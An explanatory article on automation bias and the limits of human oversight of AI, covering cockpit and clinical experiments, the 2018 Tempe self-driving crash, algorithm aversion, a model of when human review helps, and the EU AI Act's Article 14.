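# Automation bias and the limits of human oversight of AI

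## What is automation bias, and why does it occur?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers later found it in medicine and industrial process control. It matters for artificial intelligence because many safety plans and laws depend on human oversight, meaning people monitoring, checking, overriding or stopping an automated system in use. Oversight adds little if the people responsible for it defer to the system.

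A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 is an unusually well-documented case of such a check failing. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, found that the car detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it to leave that kind of emergency to the operator. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.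 The board gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's thin oversight of testing as further factors. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

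### The terms

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. *Automation Bias* (1998), a study of pilots they wrote with colleagues, became the standard reference. It defines the term as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The definition applies only if better information was available. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but has only been misinformed if nothing in the cockpit contradicts it. The paper also excludes errors by operators whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to check.

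An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, although the altimeter shows the drift. A commission error is the act of following a system's wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software recommends even though the patient's chart rules it out.

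Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to catch its failures promptly. A control-room operator who stops checking the pressure readings because the regulator has held them steady for weeks is complacent, even if the regulator never fails. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, most obviously in omission errors, but researchers identified complacency by studying people who monitor a running process, and automation bias by studying people who receive advice.

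In one common form of oversight, called human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this arrangement in a simulated life-support system, using an aid that diagnosed a fault and carried out the whole repair once the operator had confirmed its plan. In another common form, called human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which was Vasquez's role. An earlier aid for a similar simulation also worked this way, going ahead with its repair unless the operator vetoed it.

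### What the early experiments found

Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots, all used to heavily computerised cockpits, through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed and the instruments showed the failure. The pilots missed 55% of these failures. At one point, an engine fire warning appeared that no other instrument confirmed. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a real fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), but all of the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

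The shutdown itself is defensible as caution, since ignoring a real fire is far more dangerous than losing one engine for the rest of a short flight. The false memories are harder to defend, because they suggest that many of the pilots believed they had a confirmation they never had. The study lacks a comparison with pilots flying without the automation, who might have missed just as much.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using 80 students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes the design. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the gauges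 and map were always right, but that the aid was not always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or about 3%. This is the clearest evidence in the early literature that the aid itself caused the lapses, because both groups faced identical events on identical displays. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. That is the share of instructions followed, not the share of students who followed them. All but one of these students followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

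Summaries of the study often omit that the aided students did better overall. Across all 100 events, they responded correctly 88.67 times on average, compared with 83.68 times for the unaided students. But the aid made performance much worse when it was wrong, which is exactly when an overseer is supposed to be useful.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, reports the central experiment on complacency. Across two experiments, 40 people without flight training worked at a simulated cockpit. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the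 system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When monitoring the automation was their only task, people caught nearly all of the failures even with constant reliability. Participants could therefore detect the failures, but they missed many when the system's reliability was constant and they had other tasks to do.

### Why people stop checking

Mosier and Skitka favor the explanation that people rely on automation to save effort. People tend to give a decision no more thought than it seems to need, and a cue that is usually right lets them decide with little thought. A rival explanation is that people overrate the machine and treat it as a more capable judge than themselves. A third draws on group psychology, which finds that people put in less work when others share the task. Someone with an automated aid may similarly treat it as a colleague who has taken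 over part of the responsibility.

Skitka's questionnaire data bear on all of these explanations but don't clearly favour any one. The aided students put the aid's reliability at 81% to 82%, when it was 94%. They underrated the machine and still followed most of its mistakes, which counts against the idea that overrating it is the main cause. But the students who most believed that following the aid made them more accurate also made more errors (a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.59 with commission errors). So did those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility (0.44 and 0.66). However, about 40 people gave these answers after the task, and a student who had relied on the aid for an hour might report having offloaded responsibility because that describes what happened. Later work by Skitka's group, which Jovchevski and colleagues review, found only a weak link between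 commission errors and a belief that computers decide better. The group argued that such beliefs matter most when the contrary information is easy to see, and that effort and vigilance matter more when people have to look for it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias together and explained both in terms of attention. In their account, a person's initial readiness to rely on automation depends on personality and attitudes to technology. A system that works well and consistently increases that readiness. When the person also has other work to do, the automated task seems to need no supervision, so they shift their attention to tasks that visibly need it. They can do this without deciding to stop checking the automation.

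This neglect reinforces itself because nothing goes wrong at first. Each stretch without a failure makes the skipped checks seem unnecessary, so the person makes fewer of them, and their understanding of what the system is doing gradually goes out of date. The problem stays hidden until the system fails and the person misses the failure, notices it late, or accepts a wrong recommendation that a look at the raw data would have exposed. If the person does notice a failure, they start paying closer attention again.

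The account fits the 1993 results well. People have reason to keep checking a system whose reliability keeps changing, and a person with only one task has nothing else to attend to. Manzey and colleagues later found some support for the part about feedback: experiencing a failure changed people's trust and checking more than a run of correct performance did. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are as susceptible as novices to automation bias and complacency, and practice alone does not overcome complacency.

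Competition between tasks can't fully explain automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it among people doing a single task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. Their attention may drift from the evidence even within one task, or they may look at the evidence and still accept the machine's answer, which would be a different failure.

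### Not looking, and looking without effect

A person who follows a machine's wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias and compare it to negligence. Or the person may have looked at the evidence but given it too little weight, which they call strong automation bias and regard as deference to the machine's authority. Manzey and colleagues add a case between these two, in which the person looks at the contrary evidence but doesn't take it in.

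Researchers can tell some of these apart in the simulated life-support system, because operators must click on each reading to see it and the computer logs the clicks. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this kind, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of these participants had not opened all the readings they needed to verify it, though a minority had checked fully and still followed the aid. Incomplete checking was worse among people who had never seen the aid fail.

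People can also follow wrong advice when they already have evidence against it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. When its advice was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They didn't have to open a display to get that evidence, so a lack of searching can't explain the error. A review process that makes reviewers open the file therefore doesn't help those who read it and still trust the machine over it.

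### Monitoring, skill and trust

Well before these experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that work is usually divided badly between people and machines. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate and to watch the machine in case it fails. But research on vigilance shows that people can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Their skill at doing the task by hand also fades without practice. A machine failure is by definition an abnormal situation, and it calls for more skill than usual from operators who now have less. Operators may therefore need more training as automation improves.

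There is some evidence that pilots lose skills when they rely on automation. The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments, without automation. The pilots thought they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five manoeuvres below the standard for US airline transport certification. Automation isn't the only possible cause, since long-haul flying and airline policies also reduce practice. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) covered a NASA study which found that pilots who rely too much on automation can also lose the reasoning skills they need to adapt to an unexpected situation.

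*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) measures the problem Bainbridge described. In one experiment, participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. Everything worked for six trials, but on the seventh the line led into a table. Participants using the autopilot performed best in the first six trials and worst in the seventh. Wickens finds the same pattern in a meta-analysis of such studies. As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves, but people cope worse when the automation fails. They cope worst with the first failure because they do not expect it.

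*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats the problem as one of trust, defined as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a system beyond its abilities, and too little leads them to neglect a system that would have helped. Trust should also rise and fall with the system's ability in different conditions and at different times. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

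On average, Skitka's students trusted the aid slightly less than it deserved, but this did not make them cautious users. Matching trust to average reliability is not enough, because a person who thinks an aid is right 82% of the time still needs a way to tell which cases make up the other 18%. The students could tell only by looking at the gauges.

### Is it a mistake to stop checking?

Neville Moray raised the most serious objection to this research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), written with Toshiyuki Inagaki, and in later work. Checking takes time and attention, so a sensible monitor will rarely check a system that almost never fails, and will therefore miss some failures. A missed failure does not by itself show complacency. To show that, a researcher has to establish that the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

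The point is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a given piece of advice is wrong, *L* the loss from following it when it is, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always exposes the error, checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

The automated aid in Skitka's experiment gave 94 instructions, six of them wrong, so checking every instruction was worthwhile only if a wrong button press was at least sixteen times as bad as having to glance at the gauges. That may not have been true for a student earning course credit, but it plainly is for an airline captain about to shut down an engine.

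Parasuraman and Manzey accepted Moray's standard and replied that some experiments meet it. The life-support studies compared the readings people opened with the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis, and many people opened too few. This answers only part of the objection, because an ideal monitor in Moray's sense might also skip some verification if the stakes were low enough, and a simulation has no real stakes. It is still unclear how much of the measured behaviour is a bias in the strict sense and how much is a reasonable response to a mostly reliable machine. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the monitor as a safeguard, because a monitor who checks one case in twenty will let most failures through, even if checking that rarely is rational.

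### What accidents can and cannot establish

Crashes like the one in Tempe are the most vivid evidence for automation bias and complacency, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments. Investigators study the trips that end in a crash, so they don't know how often operators were just as inattentive and nothing happened. They also have no comparable group of operators without automation. Several things tend to go wrong at once, and investigators can't test the effect of each one separately. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, had cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars.

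The diagnosis of complacency was also an inference. Video showed that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 continuous seconds on an earlier pass along the same road. The NTSB relied on existing research, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, when it called such distraction a typical effect of complacency. The crash therefore isn't independent evidence for the theory that investigators used to explain it. People also look at their phones in cars that they are driving themselves. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision, but we can't infer from that how many operators would still be attentive after months of watching a car drive itself.

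Accidents involve real danger and long familiarity, which an hour in a simulator can't reproduce. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The laboratory systems also failed every few minutes, while an automated system in service may run for weeks without a fault. The board noted that people are worse at detecting rarer failures, so they may well miss a larger share of failures in the systems they actually oversee than they did in the simulators.

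## When do people follow wrong advice from AI, and when do they reject good advice?

The experiments of the 1990s used autopilots and warning systems. Newer experiments give people advice from AI, or from something they believe is AI, often on tasks similar to their daily work. They confirm that people follow wrong advice, but also show that people disregard advice that would have helped them.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

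In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study.

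Experience therefore seems to help somewhat in radiology, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from older studies that experts are as susceptible to automation bias as novices. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) also suggests that experience helps. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both cases.

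Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, but didn't test them without advice. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing the help of correct suggestions. Radiologists working alone would probably rate more than one mammogram in five correctly, so the wrong suggestions very likely did harm, but the study can't show how much.

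Two other studies did measure performance without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, which means they made more omission errors with the AI. In the other study, Jabbour's team gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI model. The clinicians' accuracy fell below their unaided baseline, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

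Language models may make the problem worse, because they can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

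Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice affected only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the affected cases was about 23 points.

This trial had no unaided group either, so the gap could reflect harm from bad advice, the loss of good advice, or both. If physicians working alone would have scored 85%, the whole gap is harm, but if they would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations left them no worse off overall than having none. The trial also had no untrained group, so although 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors, it may have reduced them.

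People can keep believing an AI's wrong advice even when they see results that contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, who treated fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians saw after each decision whether the patient recovered. They still judged the drug more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, even in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect.

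### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses about as much in both cases. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how people take advice.

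*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers responded differently to a suggested mark depending on who they were told had given it. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then gave their own mark. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient.

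When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the right mark if they thought an AI had made the suggestion. They were off by an average of 1.39 points with the human label, and by about 0.30 points (22%) more with the AI label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. But teachers in all four groups were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, so the label accounted for little of the total error.

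Goulas and colleagues found that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both the harsh and lenient conditions. This fits poorly with their suggestion that harshness made the AI look competent. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been partly justifying what they had already done.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether a bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave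 less readily than a human's.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The tasks included guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

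The two findings are compatible because the conditions differed. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and had to choose between it and a human. Logg's participants had no feedback on its mistakes and could combine its advice with their own estimates. People also rely on a system more when they see its strengths before its weaknesses, according to research cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's study therefore favoured over-reliance. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

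Effort and attitude also affect how much people defer to AI. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

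Professionals can be averse to AI even when they have no history with the system, and can misread its results when they do use them. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians then received further evidence, presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test result. Both were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Those who did use the AI wrongly treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, and such misreadings led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

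A trial that Sánchez describes may show the same reluctance to accept advice from language models. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

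### Judges, recruiters and lenders

Officials and managers often accept some of an AI's recommendations and reject others. This is useful only if they reject the bad ones.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can go free on a written promise. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them. The assessment is a formula that uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes. The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests.

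The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. The judge did not reliably pick the right recommendations to override, but following all of them would have been worse, because the formula recommended cash bail for more people who would not have committed a new crime if released than the judge did. The judge's resistance therefore isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since the advice was no better than the judge's own judgment.

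These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, in one county. The researchers can't observe what people given cash bail would have done if released without it, so they could only calculate a range for the formula's performance. Other studies favour the algorithm, so whether a judge should override a tool more or less often depends on the tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes simulations in which algorithms reduce crime and racial disparities compared with judges, who struggle especially with high-risk defendants. In one, even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that the judges were inconsistent. These simulations rest on assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve.

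In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), European Commission researchers tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants in 12 pairings, either alone or with help from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate.

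The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

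Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men instead. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. An AI can thus make decisions discriminatory overall even if its users often ignore it, because it pushes all the decisions in the same direction. Participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed or repaid a loan, so, like many professionals, they had a financial reason to overlook discrimination.

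Gaudeul and colleagues also review earlier research suggesting that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. Their own evidence for this is mixed. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more strongly with an AI than without one.

### Do the results carry over to real work?

Many of the experiments used online workers who gained little from being right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this inflates automation bias. Among the studies it covers, five that found the bias hired workers through Amazon's online marketplace for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also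 gave experts realistic tasks from their own fields.

Professional training may protect people against following wrong advice more than against rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US military cadets at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered first, then saw advice and could switch. The public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

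The medical studies show that professional status is not enough to stop people from following wrong advice. The physicians in Vinas's experiments made the same mistakes as the general public in an earlier version. But they were an online sample working with imaginary patients, and they did not know whether anyone had tested the AI, so they may have deferred to it because they reasonably assumed someone had. Dratsch's radiologists and Qazi's physicians faced no real consequences either.

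Real stakes could make professionals more careful. But the AI systems they use are wrong less often than the one in Dratsch's test, where 30% of suggestions were wrong, and rarer errors are easier to miss. We don't know which effect is stronger. The best evidence from practice on overall performance is a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The trial tested radiologists and AI together, so we can't tell from it how well the radiologists caught the AI's errors.

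### When review makes decisions worse

Reviewers leave errors in place when they follow wrong advice and add new ones when they reject good advice. Suppose an AI errs in 10 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, which removes four, but also changes 5% of its 90 right answers to wrong ones, which adds 4.5. That leaves 10.5 errors, slightly more than the 10 there would have been without review.

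In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *f* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *f* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The same reviewer can therefore be useful with a poor system and harmful with a good one:

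| AI errors per 100 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.95 | 5.55 |

If an AI gets 1% of answers wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones makes the error rate more than five times as high. Even if the reviewer caught every error, the wrong changes would leave 4.95 errors per 100 answers, up from one. To break even while correcting 40% of errors, the reviewer could change only about one right answer in 250 to a wrong one.

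A rough calculation from Dratsch's figures suggests that inexperienced radiologists lost more accuracy by departing from right suggestions than they gained by correcting wrong ones, although the study is famous for automation bias. They gave a wrong rating about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right, and a right rating about 20% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates hold for the 40 mammograms that included the wrong suggestions, they got about 62% right. Accepting every suggestion, including the planted errors, would have given 70%. Very experienced readers got about 71% by the same calculation, barely better than that.

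The formula counts all errors equally, which is often inappropriate. A reviewer who adds five false alarms but catches one missed cancer may be worth having. Ben-Michael and colleagues vary the weight given to each kind of mistake. They find that the judge alone is clearly preferable to the formula alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Below that ratio, their data don't show which is better.

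The illustration also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way whatever the AI's error rate. A person working with a very accurate system would probably override it less, and so would spoil fewer right answers but also correct a smaller share of its errors. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers help has to measure both rates on the system they use.

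## Do laws requiring human oversight secure a real check?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. It lists what overseers must be able to do, but doesn't set how many of a system's errors they must correct or how many of its right answers they may wrongly override.

### What Article 14 requires

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. Most of Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the body that uses the system) to put in place, or do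 both. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
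- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers room to argue about how much each one demands.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because two officers who each wrongly confirm half of all false matches will both confirm only a quarter of them if they judge independently. If the second officer just goes along with the first, half still get through. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is a large exception, because police and border agencies are among the most obvious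 users of the technology.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The EU postponed them to give its standards body time to publish technical standards that providers can follow, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Because the article does not apply yet, there is no record of how it works in practice, and any verdict on it has to rest on its text and on experience with other systems.

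### A duty to make people aware

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) is the most detailed legal analysis of the automation bias clause. They believe the clause is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found almost nothing in the drafting history to explain why legislators chose this bias over others, such as algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the EU AI Act's duty on automation bias and the causes of that bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, time pressure, training and whether anyone holds reviewers to account, all of which the deployer controls. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation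 bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together and extend the duty to deployers. Otherwise, a provider could meet its obligation with a warning in the manual even if the deployer gives reviewers thirty seconds per case.

Even a sincere effort to raise awareness may achieve little. Experimenters warned both Skitka's students and the professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, but bad advice still swayed them.

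The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a regulator could treat biased decisions as evidence that the provider had failed, but one bad decision rarely proves bias, since the reviewer may have weighed the evidence and still got it wrong. To show a pattern, an investigator needs many decisions or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could look at what the overseers were told and check the time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

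An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been, and in many fields people disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats a recruitment tool as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. An overseer who accepts this result may have deferred to the machine, or may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one candidate is not meaningful in so small a group. EU discrimination law sets no fixed ratio that would settle the question.

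A provider worried about liability could also push overseers to reject too many outputs, for example by displaying doubts about every one. Article 14 does not mention a bias towards rejection. Laux and Ruschemeier think legislators may have preferred human mistakes to giving machines more power, but a person who loses a loan or a job to a mistaken override might not share that preference. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. That would help with the vagueness, though filling in a checklist can become a formality.

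### The case for Article 14

The power to override and stop a system is useful even if overseers miss most individual errors. A complaint, a journalist's question or a strange pattern in the records can reveal a fault that no reviewer noticed. Someone then needs the authority and the technical means to reverse the decisions and halt the system before it makes more errors. Article 14 makes the technical means a condition of selling the product, and Article 26 requires deployers to give a competent person the authority.

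Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, set out three further reasons for human oversight. People may correct errors and bias, they can be held responsible when a machine can't, and they can respond to circumstances that a fixed rule ignores. Their example of the last is a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home. Experiments that measure only accuracy will miss that benefit. But Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly provides for these aims. Among other gaps, it has too little on how organisations should arrange oversight and nothing on how long a person should keep doing it, although vigilance declines with time.

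A stop button is also useless to someone who isn't watching. The operator in the Tempe crash could have braked at any moment.

### "Based solely on"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the person consents or a contract requires the decision. In those cases, the person is generally entitled to ask for human intervention.

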